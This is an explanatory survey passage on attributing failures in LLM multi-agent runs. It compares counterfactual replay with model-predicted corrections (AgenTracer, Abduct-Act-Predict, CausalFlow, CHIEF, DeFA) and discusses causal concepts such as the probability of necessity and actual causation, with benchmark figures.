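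A recovery can lead the search to the wrong step. Suppose the chance of success drops from 80% to 20% at step 25, when the agents lose a file, rises to 70% at step 35, when they find it again, and falls to zero at step 50. The midpoint lies between steps 25 and 35, so the search turns to the first half and ends at step 25, although the agents repaired that damage. Shen and colleagues found recoveries this clear in only two of the 47 runs they measured, but gradual losses were common. Halving also returns a step for those runs, even if no single step stands out.

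Chance can also make the search discard the wrong half, and it never revisits a discarded half. If the true success rate at a midpoint is 70%, there is a 16% chance that fewer than half of five continuations will succeed. Halving also cannot search over corrections, because each step has its own correction, and a success at step 9 is no reason to expect one at step 5 or 12.

Shen and colleagues ran eight continuations at each saved point, then halved the distance between neighbouring points whose success rates differed by at least 25 percentage points, for up to three pairs. Next, they raised both ends of the largest drop to 32 continuations. With further checks, this took an average of 331 continuations per run, compared with about 1,900 for running 32 at every step of a 60-step run. The largest drop ended up with 32 continuations on both sides in only 13 of the 47 runs. In the others, the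 drop they had chosen to confirm shrank with more data, and a previously smaller, unconfirmed drop became the largest.

### AgenTracer: replaying once to train a model

Zhang and colleagues built AgenTracer to run one set of replays and then diagnose new failures from the log alone. They collected runs from six multi-agent systems on coding, mathematics and general assistant tasks, and labelled them in two ways.

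For a failed run, the language model DeepSeek-R1 receives the log, any error messages and the correct answer. Starting at the first step, it proposes a small correction, with instructions not to reveal the full solution, and the agents produce a new run with that correction. If the new run also fails, the search moves to the next step. It stops at the first success and labels the corrected step as the decisive error. For a successful run, the model instead proposes a specific fault, such as returning the wrong type of value from a function. If the altered run fails, the altered step is labeled the decisive error.

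The resulting dataset, TracerTraj-2.5K, has 2,476 labelled runs: 1,288 from coding, 630 from mathematics and 558 from general tasks. The procedure replays each step once and has no placebo, so the label is wrong if a run recovers by chance or if an altered run fails for an unrelated reason.

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. Half of the reward was for naming the right agent and half was for naming the right step. An answer one step away earned 61% of the step reward, and an answer two steps away earned 14%. The table compares the trained model, AgenTracer-8B, with others on Who&When, with none of them given the task's correct answer.

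| Percentage named correctly | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer-8B | 63.8 | 20.7 | 63.7 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 39.5 | 3.5 | 60.3 | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0 | 19.0 | 51.1 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 65.1 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7 | 6.9 | 57.1 | 25.9 |

Training clearly improved the small model. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4 in naming the step is much less certain, because the gap on the 58 long logs is a single log, and Sonnet 4 was ahead on the short ones. Larger models have since passed the small model on the short logs without special training, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scoring 45% to 50%.

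On 266 runs held out from its own dataset, AgenTracer-8B identified the labelled step in 18.9% of coding runs, 57.6% of mathematics runs and 35.6% of general runs. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 11.0%, 46.0% and 29.8%. The same procedure produced the test labels and AgenTracer-8B's training data, so AgenTracer-8B may have scored higher partly by reproducing that procedure's mistakes.

In a more practical test, the agents received the model's diagnoses and had up to three further attempts. Performance improved by 4.8% to 14.2% across several systems and benchmarks. Two general self-criticism methods, both using GPT-4.1, did worse, and one of them lowered a system's accuracy by 5.5% by the third attempt.

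The main objection to the dataset comes from Who&When Pro, the larger benchmark of planted errors. As Pakhomov and Nijkamp report it, AgenTracer regenerates the whole run, so the steps before the change can differ from the original. In the camera run, the investigator might correct the analyst at step 6 while the researcher, whose step is also regenerated, happens to read the dollar price correctly. The run would then succeed and the label would name the analyst, even though the researcher's step had also changed. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), Who&When Pro avoids this by repeating the original steps exactly, with stored tool results, up to the planted error.

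Nobody has reported how often AgenTracer's runs drift. By its formal definition, AgenTracer regenerates only the steps after the correction, but the paper does not explain how the software restores the earlier ones. If the software does not restore them, drift is a real risk, because more than half of the repeated runs in the study of 54 successful web tasks failed without any planted fault.

### Use outside benchmarks

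As of October 2026, there appears to be no published case in which counterfactual replay explained a failure in a deployed system or was used in that year's investigations of AI agent incidents. Some teams may use it informally, since developers can already buy tools that restart a recorded run from a chosen step.

The closest published work, *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026), specifies a replay test as part of a standard for safety evidence, but its first version only checks whether the records would allow a replay. It scores each recorded decision on six conditions, including whether the policies in force at the time are on record. It does not yet take the agent's permissions into account, or check whether an investigator could re-create the environment and its side effects. Checking the records takes almost no compute compared with running 600 continuations, so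 it makes sense to do it before any replay.

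## Predicting the corrected run without executing it

Even a well-planned search can take hundreds of continuations, and investigators cannot restore some old runs at all. They can instead have a language model read the log, imagine a correction and predict whether the run would then have succeeded. This takes a few model calls and needs no snapshots, tools or websites. But the agents never run again, so the procedure does not test whether the prediction was right.

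### Abduct-Act-Predict: three stages in one prompt

West, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Abduct, Act, Predict*, applied this idea to the multi-agent logs in Who&When. Their software first puts a number and the agent's name in front of every entry in the log. A single prompt then gives the model the whole log and asks it to work through three stages for each error it considers:

1. Abduction: name the hidden reason for the suspect action, such as a gap in the agent's knowledge, a false assumption or a misreading of the user's question.
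2. Action: write the smallest concrete correction, meaning what the agent should have done at that step.
3. Prediction: imagine the next three to five turns after the correction, and judge whether the task would then have succeeded.

The answer is the earliest step whose correction leads to a predicted success. In the camera run, a model might infer that the researcher treated every price as euros. It would rewrite the report with "500 dollars" and predict that the planner would pass the figure on and the analyst would convert it and name shop B. It would then name step 4, unless it had already predicted success from correcting an earlier step.

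West and colleagues describe the stages with three equations:

- Abduction: εₜ ← argmax_ε P(ε | s₀, …, sₜ, aₜ, Z(τ) = 1)
- Action: do(aₜ ← a*ₜ)
- Prediction: Z(τ*) = g(s₀, …, sₜ, s*ₜ₊₁, …), where s*ₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, a*ₜ, εₜ)

Here s is the state, a the action and ε the hidden factors. The function f gives the next state, g gives the outcome, and an asterisk marks anything that belongs to the corrected run. The equations describe what the prompt is supposed to approximate, but the model does not calculate any of these quantities.

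### How the stages differ from Pearl's three steps

| Step | In a structural causal model | In Abduct-Act-Predict |
|---|---|---|
| Abduction | Infers every noise value that fits the whole log | The model names one likely reason for one action |
| Action | Replaces one equation | The model describes a replacement, which nobody puts into the run |
| Prediction | Computes the remaining events from the equations | The model imagines a few turns and judges the outcome |

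The action stage is the closest match, since both versions replace a single action with a chosen one. They infer different things in the abduction stage. In the earlier version of the camera run where only the checker acted at random, the noise that mattered was the checker's draw at step 9. The term εₜ belongs to the suspect step, so the equations leave out later agents' random choices. The reason for the researcher's mistake no longer matters once the correction replaces the report, unless the same misunderstanding returns at a later step. Naming the reason may still help the model write a sensible correction.

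The prediction stage differs most from a replay because the model has to predict what the agents and tools would have done instead of running them. One log is not enough to determine how often the checker opens shop B's page. The model also answers yes or no, although the same-run and how-often questions both require a probability. Predicting five turns after step 4 covers the camera run up to the checker's review, but the longest Who&When logs have 130 steps, so five turns after a correction near the start of one would leave more than a hundred steps unexamined.

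### What the accuracy figures measure

West and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for their own method and for the three Who&When methods they compared it with.

| Percentage of runs with the labelled step named | Short logs (126) | Long logs (58) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 28.57 | 13.79 |
| Step by step | 27.78 | 18.97 |
| All at once | 16.67 | 12.07 |
| Abduct-Act-Predict | 47.46 | 29.31 |
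| Same, without abduction | 41.11 | 20.69 |
| Same, without prediction | 40.32 | 17.24 |
| Same, without step numbers | 17.78 | not reported |

The full prompt took about 25% more time and tokens than the all-at-once question. Its accuracy at naming the agent was only slightly higher in the short logs (65.40% against 63.49%) but much higher in the long ones (58.62% against 27.59%).

All these figures measure agreement with human annotators, who also worked by reading the logs. West and colleagues executed no corrected runs, so even when a model named the labelled step, the figures do not show whether correcting it would have made the run succeed.

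Most of the gain on the short logs depends on the step numbers. Without them, the three-stage prompt scores 17.78%, about one point above the all-at-once question. The ablations do not include the all-at-once question with numbered steps, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain comes from the causal reasoning. Removing abduction or prediction from the numbered version lowers the short-log score by 6 to 7 points, which suggests that these stages help.

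Numbering could matter this much if models often find the right message and then miscount its position. Results in *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. When asked the all-at-once question, GLM-5.2, a newer model, identified the exact step in 17.9% of the 184 logs but came within one step in 46.7%. The near misses may also occur because an error often spans two neighbouring steps, such as a tool call and the message that reports its result.

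The headline figures of 47.46% on the short logs and 29.31% on the long ones may also be a little high. In a separate ablation, West and colleagues added formal criteria for causes to the prompt (that they precede the failure and are necessary and sufficient for it) and found no significant benefit. They kept the version without the criteria, which scored 43.81% on the short logs and 23.10% on the long ones in this ablation, and they do not explain why these scores are lower.

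### CausalFlow: execute where possible, predict elsewhere

*CausalFlow*, the single-agent tool that tries several corrections at each step, executes the corrected run if a program can check the result. Otherwise, a language model predicts or grades the outcome. In tests on failures from four benchmarks, *CausalFlow* tried three corrections per step.

| Benchmark | Type of task | How CausalFlow checked a correction | Failed runs repaired |
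|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Short Python programs | Executed the code against tests | 201 of 488 (41.2%) |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | Model prediction | 173 of 330 (52.4%) |
| SealQA Hard | Questions that need web searches | Model grading | 32 of 146 (21.9%) |
| MedBrowseComp | Medical questions that need web searches | Model grading | 149 of 335 (44.5%) |

About 64% of the 555 "validated" repairs, out of 1,299 failures overall, therefore rest on a model's judgement rather than on execution. One appendix lists GSM8K among the executed benchmarks, while the main text and two other appendices call it predicted. The MBPP counts are also inconsistent, with 523 passes and 488 failures reported for 947 problems.

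The two modes cover different tasks, so comparing their repair rates does not measure how accurate the predictions are. The developers had people audit 30 graded repairs from each of the two web benchmarks. Excluding unclear cases, the people agreed with the grader on 20 of 22 repairs in SealQA Hard and 25 of 29 in MedBrowseComp. With samples this small, the true agreement rates could be anywhere from about 70% to 95% or more. The audit covered only repaired logs that the grader had accepted, so it does not show how many good corrections the grader rejected. It also does not show whether the live agent would have produced those logs.

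The developers' prompts also include the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. When they removed the answer, the success rate of the proposed corrections fell from 62.6% to 41.4% on SealQA Hard and from 64.7% to 58.7% on MedBrowseComp, but rose from 54.3% to 60.6% on MBPP. The developers argue that the answer helps more when no test limits what counts as a valid repair. Leakage would produce the same pattern, because a correction that hints at the answer can satisfy a grader but cannot make faulty code pass its tests. GSM8K fits neither explanation neatly, because its rate barely changed even though a model predicted its outcomes. However, that test used a different, smaller model.

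Prediction was also no cheaper than execution in this study. Dividing the reported costs by the number of failed runs gives about 2 cents per failure on MBPP and 8 to 11 cents on the other three benchmarks. The comparison is rough because these costs include the original runs and the benchmarks used different models, but running a short program against its tests costs almost nothing. Prediction saves money mainly when the alternative is to restart an agent with many steps left to take.

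### FALAT, CHIEF and DeFA

Three later methods also judge corrections from the log of a multi-agent run, but they first work out how the steps depend on each other.

FALAT, Rafi and colleagues' method, narrows the log to three candidate steps. For each one, a model is given the step and its two neighbours and assesses whether the error began there and whether correcting that step alone would recover the right answer. It then compares the chosen step with the two steps on either side, generating arguments for and against each. The best result on the short Who&When logs was 46.0%. Rafi and colleagues tested FALAT without three of its other components but never without the imagined correction, so the correction's contribution is unknown.

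CHIEF, from Wang, Wu and colleagues' *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), divides the run into subtasks and has a model write a checklist of what each one should have achieved. It then works backwards from the failure to find steps that don't meet their subtask's checklist. A final stage, called "counterfactual attribution", rules out steps that only passed on an earlier error and errors that the agents later corrected. This stage traces errors through the log and does not simulate a corrected run, so CHIEF is further from a replay than Abduct-Act-Predict. Removing the stage lowered accuracy at matching the labels from 52.00% to 34.12% on the short logs and from 29.31% to 22.41% on the long ones.

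DeFA maps how information passes between steps and how errors spread, then uses a model to compare the suspect steps. The comparison covers whether the agent could feasibly have acted correctly at each step, and whether the run would have succeeded if it had continued from there. The feasibility test resembles the rule that a correction should contain only what the agent could have known. DeFA identified the labelled step in 52.7% of all 184 Who&When logs, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps.

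Published scores for these methods are hard to compare. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method identified the labelled step. The last row comes from FAMAS, which repeats the failed run many times and compares the repetitions statistically.

| Method | Source of the figures | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF, correct answer given | Wang and colleagues | 52.00 | 29.31 |
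| CHIEF, no answer given | Wang and colleagues | 45.60 | 29.31 |
| CHIEF, rerun with DeepSeek V3.2 | Rafi and colleagues | 30.0 | 10.3 |
| FALAT with DeepSeek V3.2 | Rafi and colleagues | 38.0 | 29.1 |
| FAMAS, correct answer given | Wang and colleagues | 23.81 | 41.38 |

CHIEF's own tests also used DeepSeek V3.2, with its reasoning mode on, yet CHIEF scored far lower when Rafi and colleagues ran it. Differences in settings may explain part of the gap. A lead of a few points is weak evidence that a method is better when its competitor's score can vary this much between papers.

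FAMAS, the only method in the table that runs the agents again, did best on the long logs by 12 points. It used about 432,000 tokens per long log, compared with about 55,000 for CHIEF. FAMAS doesn't test corrections, so its lead doesn't show that replaying a corrected run works better than predicting it. But the result does suggest that running a long task again provides information that a single log lacks.

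### Checking predictions against executed replays

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have directly compared a model's predictions of corrected agent runs with the results of executing them, so the accuracy of these predictions is unknown. A study making this comparison would have a model predict the outcomes of specific corrections to failed runs, execute each correction several times from a restored state, and report how often the predictions were right.

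The closest evidence comes from *ReplayRCA*, because a model that proposes a correction is implicitly predicting that it will work. Even the best model's corrections failed in about 44% of continuations, though the benchmark used failures chosen for their persistence. It also gives no information about steps the models did not propose.

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) runs a related test on a language-model agent that controls a technical system. It compares estimates of how the system would have performed under a different user request with the true values. The best method's estimates were closer to the true values than those of a method that needed access to the real system. A plausible reason is that rerunning the real system introduces new random events, which make it harder to reconstruct a particular past run. The study estimates performance over time, so its result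 may not carry over to locating the step that caused a failure.

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) combines prediction with a small number of replays. A predictor first estimates the effect of every action in a set of runs, meaning how much that action changed the outcome compared with a randomly drawn alternative. The software then picks some actions at random, restores the state before each, and runs both the original action and an alternative to the end. For these actions, it corrects the estimate as follows:

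corrected estimate = prediction + (observed difference − prediction) / probability of being picked.

Actions that the software does not replay keep their predicted values. Suppose the predictor gives 100 harmless actions an effect of 0.3 each, and the software replays each with a probability of 10%. About 90 keep the value 0.3. Replaying the other ten shows no difference on average, so their corrected estimates average 0.3 + (0 − 0.3)/0.1 = −2.7. The average over all 100 is then (90 × 0.3 − 10 × 2.7)/100 = 0, which is correct.

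The average comes out right even if the predictor is poor, as long as nobody adjusts the predictor after seeing the replays. A better predictor reduces the noise, but replays are still needed. The example's estimate of −2.7 is meaningless for any single action, so the correction works for averages over many decisions, as in training an agent, but cannot identify the step that caused a particular run to fail.

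### When a prediction is good enough

Predictions that are often wrong can still help choose where to replay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that correcting exactly one of 60 steps would rescue the run, and that a model has an 80% chance of judging each step correctly. It will flag about 12 harmless steps, and it will flag the right one 80% of the time. Testing each flagged step with five corrected and five placebo continuations takes about 126 continuations on average, compared with 600 for testing every step.

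The same predictions are almost useless for identifying the decisive step, because only about 6% of the flagged steps would be the right one. Naming the earliest flagged step would be even worse, because if the decisive step is number 30, the model will almost certainly have flagged a harmless step before it.

Real shortlists miss some causes too. DeFA's final set of suspects contained the labelled step in 83.2% of the Who&When logs, though Deng and colleagues do not give the usual size of the set. On the long logs, FALAT's best result within five steps of the label was 53.4%. If no correction on the shortlist works, the investigator can widen the search. A shortlist that contains a late step but omits an earlier one is more dangerous. In the camera run, a shortlist with the checker's review but without the researcher's report would produce a flip at step 9, and the investigator might stop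 there.

Predictions should be most reliable when everything the agents need next is already in the log. For example, once the researcher reports 450 euros, a model can easily predict the comparison with 480 euros. Predictions should be least reliable when the correction sends an agent somewhere new. If the researcher had opened a third shop's page, a model reading the log would have to guess the price. A capable model may also overestimate the agent, predicting that it finishes the task when it would actually make another mistake two steps later. Liao and Liang's experiments showed that the best correction can change with the model that continues the run.

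An investigator needs executed replays to estimate a success rate, compare a correction with a placebo, or test a repair before relying on it. Labels for training a diagnostic model also need executed replays, because a model trained on predictions could learn the predictor's mistakes along with its insights. Assigning responsibility from a prediction alone means relying on an opinion about the log, without having observed the corrected run.

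A team that diagnoses many failures can measure the accuracy of its predictions by recording the predicted outcome for a random selection of corrections, including some that the model expects to fail, and then replaying each one several times. If 18 of 20 predictions are right, the 95% interval for the true accuracy is about 70% to 97%. That estimate applies only to similar agents and tasks, and the team would need to measure accuracy again after changing the predicting model.

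## What a changed or unchanged outcome shows about cause

Suppose an investigator replays step 4 of the camera run many times and finds that the agents fail 80% of the time when the researcher repeats "B: 500 euros" and 40% of the time when the report reads "B: 500 dollars". In the second case, they usually fail because nobody converts the price. The correction clearly helps, but it is less clear what that implies about the cause of the logged failure.

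### What a reliable flip supports

The replays support only the claim that changing "500 euros" to "500 dollars" in the researcher's report lowers these four agents' failure rate from about 80% to about 40% when they continue from the end of step 3 of this run.

That statement applies only to the prefix, agents and correction tested. A different prefix might have left the analyst with an exchange rate and made the correction more effective. Different agents might have gained nothing from the correction, as Liao and Liang found when a stronger model took over. A correction that also converted the price would have had a larger effect. The size of the drop is also uncertain. If the rates come from 20 replays in each group, with 16 failures in one and 8 in the other, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about 10 to 62 percentage points.

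A changed outcome alone does not show that the failure began at the replayed step, that nothing else caused it, that the agent was at fault, or that the investigator's explanation of the error was right.

An example from *ReplayRCA* shows why a changed outcome does not identify where the failure began. An agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy at step 5 repairs the run, and so does correcting the refund at step 40. Canale and Soulis accept both repairs and warn that an effective intervention is not the same as a root cause. The earliest-step rule would favour step 5, but the agent could have read the policy at any point before step 40, so the investigator partly chooses which step counts as the one where it should have read the policy.

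The two types of repair worked about equally well in the benchmark. Corrections that made the agent read something it had skipped raised the success rate by 41.1 percentage points on average, and corrections that redid the faulty operation raised it by 46.5. The failures differed between the two groups, so the gap is weak evidence that one type of repair works better.

A changed outcome doesn't rule out other causes either, since correcting the checker at step 9 can also make the camera run succeed. Runs with several errors are common. In TRAIL, a set of 143 agent logs in which people marked the errors, 81% of the logs contain more than one error and the average is four, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026). Not every marked error contributes to the failure, but an investigator who stops at the first changed outcome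 won't find out which of the others do.

A changed outcome also does not show that the agent whose step was corrected was at fault. Correcting the analyst's verdict at step 7 would make the camera run succeed, although the analyst correctly compared the figures it received.

A correction can work even if the explanation behind it is incomplete. In 33 of the 62 *ReplayRCA* failures, the agent needed information from images, such as a handwritten delivery date. Two of the diagnosing models could not see images, but their corrections did as well on these failures as the average model's. In 17 of the 33, the agent had never opened an image, and a model can tell it to open one without knowing what the image shows. If the run then succeeds, that is evidence that the agent needed to look at the image, but not evidence of which detail it missed.

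### The probability that the step was necessary

The replays give failure rates, but someone who wants to explain the logged failure needs a different number: the probability that this run would have succeeded with the correction. Statisticians call this the probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it as

PN = P(Y would have been false without X | X and Y both happened).

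In the camera run, X is the report "B: 500 euros" and Y is the failure. "Without X" means that the corrected report replaces it.

PN answers the same-run question, so replays with fresh draws can't measure it, but the two failure rates limit what it can be. If F₀ is the failure rate with the original step and F₁ the rate with the correction, the bounds are

max(0, F₀ − F₁) / F₀ ≤ PN ≤ min(F₀, 1 − F₁) / F₀.

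For rates of 0.8 and 0.4, the lower bound is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and the upper bound is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

Suppose there are 100 possible continuations, each with its own fixed set of random draws. Of these, 80 fail with the original report and 40 fail with the corrected one, but we can't tell from the replays how many fail in both cases. The table shows the smallest and largest possible overlap, which give the bounds.

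| Continuations, out of 100 | Largest overlap | Smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Fail with either report | 40 | 20 |
| Fail only with the original | 40 | 60 |
| Fail only with the correction | 0 | 20 |
| Succeed with either report | 20 | 0 |
| Share of the 80 original failures that the correction rescues | 50% | 75% |

The correction can rescue 75% of the failures only if it also ruins all 20 runs that would have succeeded with the original report. If it never ruins a run, a condition Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, PN is exactly 0.5. Monotonicity is plausible for many corrections but not safe to assume. For example, a correction could ruin a run if the checker opens shop B's page when a price looks odd but leaves it closed when the report looks tidy.

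Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a version of this rule. If an exposure more than doubles the risk of a disease, PN is above 0.5, so the exposure was more likely than not necessary for a particular patient's illness. Here the original report exactly doubles the failure rate, so it is on the borderline.

The bounds rest on several assumptions:

- The two failure rates are accurate. With 20 replays in each group, the lower bound of 0.5 is itself only an estimate.
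- The restored runs behave like the original, so that the logged failure is a typical member of the 80%.
- Nothing hidden affects both whether the agent makes the mistake and whether the run fails. Tian and Pearl call this exogeneity.

The last assumption can fail even when the investigator replays everything correctly. Suppose a provider serves two versions of the model under one name, and half of the replays go to each. Both versions fail 80% of the time after the wrong report, but after the corrected one the weaker version fails 60% of the time and the stronger version 20%. The replays then show average failure rates of 80% and 40%, as before. But only the weaker version misreads the page, so the logged run must have come from that version. The weaker version's failure rates are 80% and 60%, so PN lies between 0.25 and 0.5 instead of between 0.5 and 0.75.

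Knowing more about how the run works can sometimes narrow the range. *Probabilities of Causation* assumes nothing about which variables affect which, but *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes how even partial knowledge of these relationships can narrow the range.

A strong correction narrows the bounds without extra assumptions. If the run always succeeds with the correction, F₁ is 0 and both bounds equal 1. This happened in the earlier example, where the full correction, including the conversion to 450 euros, made every run succeed. However, a correction that always works is also more likely to contain the answer.

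The failure rates also bound the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that a run that succeeded with the correct step would have failed with the original. Of the 60 continuations that succeed with the corrected report, between 40 and 60 would fail with the original, so this probability is between 0.67 and 1. Who&When Pro plants errors in successful runs, which tests sufficiency, while correcting a failed run tests necessity.

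### When the outcome does not change

A step can have caused some failures even if correcting it leaves the failure rate unchanged. If the rate is 0.8 before and after the correction, the bounds allow PN to be anywhere from 0 to 0.25. If it is 0.5 before and after, PN could be anywhere from 0 to 1, because the correction might fix every failing run and break every successful one. That extreme is far-fetched, but a correction could plausibly help in some continuations and hurt in others.

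There are more ordinary reasons why a correction might not rescue a run, even if the step contributed to the failure:

| Reason | Example in the camera run | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Another error is enough to cause the failure by itself | A second researcher also reports "500 euros" | Correct both reports in the same replay |
| The correction is too weak | The researcher receives the advice "check your work" and writes the same report | Confirm that the report changed, or substitute a correct one |
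| An agent repeats the mistake | The checker asks about the price, and the researcher misreads the page again | Search the new continuations for the old error |
| The outside world is already damaged | The planner ordered the camera from shop A before the restored step | Restore the run to a point before the order |
| There are too few replays | The correction raises success from 10% to 30%, but all five replays fail | Run more replays and report the interval |

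Repeated mistakes may explain why GPT-6.1 Sol rescued far fewer runs in *ReplayRCA* when it intervened live than when it diagnosed the same failures afterwards. In the live test, a model watches a run without knowing whether it will fail, and may replace one action just before an irreversible step such as a refund. In 81% of its interventions, GPT-6.1 Sol made the agent read something instead of correcting the pending action, compared with 41% to 48% for the other four models. It also tended to step in earlier. Canale and Soulis point out that an early reminder leaves the later decision to the agent, which can make the same mistake again.

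Five of the 62 failures remained after every correction by all 13 models. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, so no single action can fix them.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that when an error damages the outside world, correcting only the history does not test the effects of that damage. The error could therefore have caused the whole failure even if the correction leaves the outcome unchanged.

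### Two errors that are each enough

Suppose two researchers both report shop B's price as 500 euros, and the analyst rejects shop B if either figure is above 480. If everything else runs without chance, the replays come out like this:

| First researcher's report | Second researcher's report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Failure |
| Corrected | Wrong | Failure |
| Wrong | Corrected | Failure |
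| Corrected | Corrected | Success |

Correcting either researcher's price alone doesn't change the outcome, so an investigator who tests one step at a time would clear both researchers. The investigator would then test the analyst's verdict, and correcting that does change the outcome. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the analyst's verdict would be the decisive step, even though the analyst followed its own rule and both researchers got the price wrong.

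The "but-for" test, which asks whether the outcome would have occurred without the action, fails here. Philosophers and computer scientists have long known that it misses cases like this. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the most influential fix, which uses structural equations to define an "actual cause", meaning a cause of one particular outcome. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews the definition and its refinements.

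This approach applies the but-for test under a contingency, which sets some of the other variables to particular values. In one version of the definition, those values can differ from what actually happened. If the second researcher had reported the right price, the outcome would have depended on the first researcher's report, so the first report counts as a cause. The second report counts as a cause by the same reasoning.

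Halpern's later, "modified" version is stricter. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) explains that an investigator may hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. The second report was wrong in the logged run, and keeping it wrong doesn't make the outcome depend on the first report. Under this version, the cause is the pair of reports, and each report is only part of it.

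In practice, both versions lead to the same experiment, which is to correct both reports at once. It is hard to know which steps to combine, because a run of 60 steps has 1,770 pairs. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) looks for causes using Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising combinations. A simpler approach is to correct the first suspected step, then diagnose one of the replays that still fails.

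Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility measures how much each cause mattered. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. In their election example, a voter in an 11–0 victory has a degree of 1/6, because five other voters have to switch sides before that one vote decides the result. In a 6–5 victory, each of the winner's voters has a degree of 1.

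Each of the two researchers who made the same mistake has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one other report has to change before changing theirs would change the outcome. Unlike Shapley shares, these degrees need not add up to a fixed total.

### A cause that forestalls another

A correction can also fail to change the outcome because something else would cause the same failure. Suppose a customer-support agent wrongly refunds 100 euros, but an automatic nightly job would have paid the same amount if the agent had not. The investigator restores the run and replaces the refund with the right one, and the job changes it back to 100 euros. The wrong refund therefore appears in every replay, with or without the correction.

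Yet the agent issued this refund, and the job did nothing. Philosophers discuss the same structure in a story that Triantafyllou and Radanovic describe as one of the well-known thought experiments on the subject. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her throw.

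The modified definition handles this case well. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so the investigator may hold that fact fixed. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle breaks whether or not he throws, whichever actual facts are held fixed.

In the refund case, the equivalent replay switches off the nightly job because it paid nothing in the original run. Correcting the agent's action then removes the wrong refund, which shows that the action caused it. The replay with the job running is also worth reporting because it shows that repairing the agent alone won't prevent the next wrong refund.

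Holding a later event fixed can mislead when the event happened only because of the step under test. Triantafyllou and colleagues give the example of a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin sees this and poisons the coffee, but would not have done so without the antidote. The victim survives. If the investigator holds the poisoning fixed and removes the antidote, the victim dies, so the bodyguard's action counts as a cause of survival, which seems wrong because the victim was never in danger.

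An ordinary replay would remove the antidote and let the assassin decide again. The victim would survive anyway, which is the more sensible answer. Halpern adds a condition about what is normal, which rules out the strange case where the assassin poisons coffee that has no antidote in it. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that this is not enough when agents act in sequence, and propose a definition that accounts for what each agent knew when it chose its action.

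A test using the card game Goofspiel measured how often the difference matters. In most games with 12 actions in total, the modified definition gave causes that conflicted with one of the paper's conditions for at least two actions. The plain but-for test did so for at least three. Goofspiel is much simpler than a team of language models, but an agent that reads other agents' messages before acting is in much the same position as the assassin.

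### Failures with no step to replace

Many agents fail by leaving something undone, so the investigator has no wrong action to correct. Naagarajan and Streif studied 596 failed runs of a single agent on τ-bench, a benchmark in which the agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. Replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of those runs (11.1%).

Their replay doesn't restart the agent. The benchmark supplies a list of correct actions for each task, and its final score depends on the state of a database. The test uses both:

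1. Apply the correct actions to a fresh copy of the database to obtain the target state.
2. Rebuild the database as it stood at each point in the failed run.
3. From each point, check whether the correct actions can still produce the target state.
4. Name the first action after which they can't.

In the other 530 runs, the correct actions would still have worked at the end. Most of these agents had simply stopped. In one airline run from a smaller set in the same study, the agent looked up the customer's details and handed the conversation to a human without making the change the customer needed. No tool reported an error, and the final message was polite.

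Naagarajan and Streif still needed a label for such runs, so they chose one by convention. They marked the point where the agent gave up, meaning the handover to a human or the last step at which it used a tool. This label says where the run ended and nothing about why. It also explains why a rule that always blames the last step agrees with the labels so often. On 38 failures with a confirmed decisive step, the best rule based only on position was right 44% of the time, about the same as random guessing at 43%. (Random guessing does well here because many of the runs are very short.)

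Under this convention, a sensible diagnosis is also marked wrong, because language models asked for the decisive step tended to name an early cause. When Naagarajan and Streif told one model that omissions are labelled at the point where the agent gives up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of airline runs and from 5% to 31% on another. The model improved because it knew which definition to use, not because it read the logs better.

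The share of failures with a confirmed step varies enormously:

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Failures | Share with a confirmed decisive step |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Llama-3.1-8B | 154 | 36.4% |
| τ-bench, retail | Llama-3.1-8B | 442 | 2.3% |
| τ²-bench, retail | GPT-4.1 | 60 | 63.3% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | GPT-4.1 | 199 | 87.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | CoderForge-32B | 198 | 7.6% |

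The 11.1% figure reflects relatively weak agents that often gave up, so it is not a general rate for AI agents. The definition of a decisive step also matters. For the coding agent, a step counts as decisive if the reference repair no longer makes the tests pass. If a step instead counts as decisive when the reference repair can no longer be applied to the code, the share rises from 7.6% to 52.4%.

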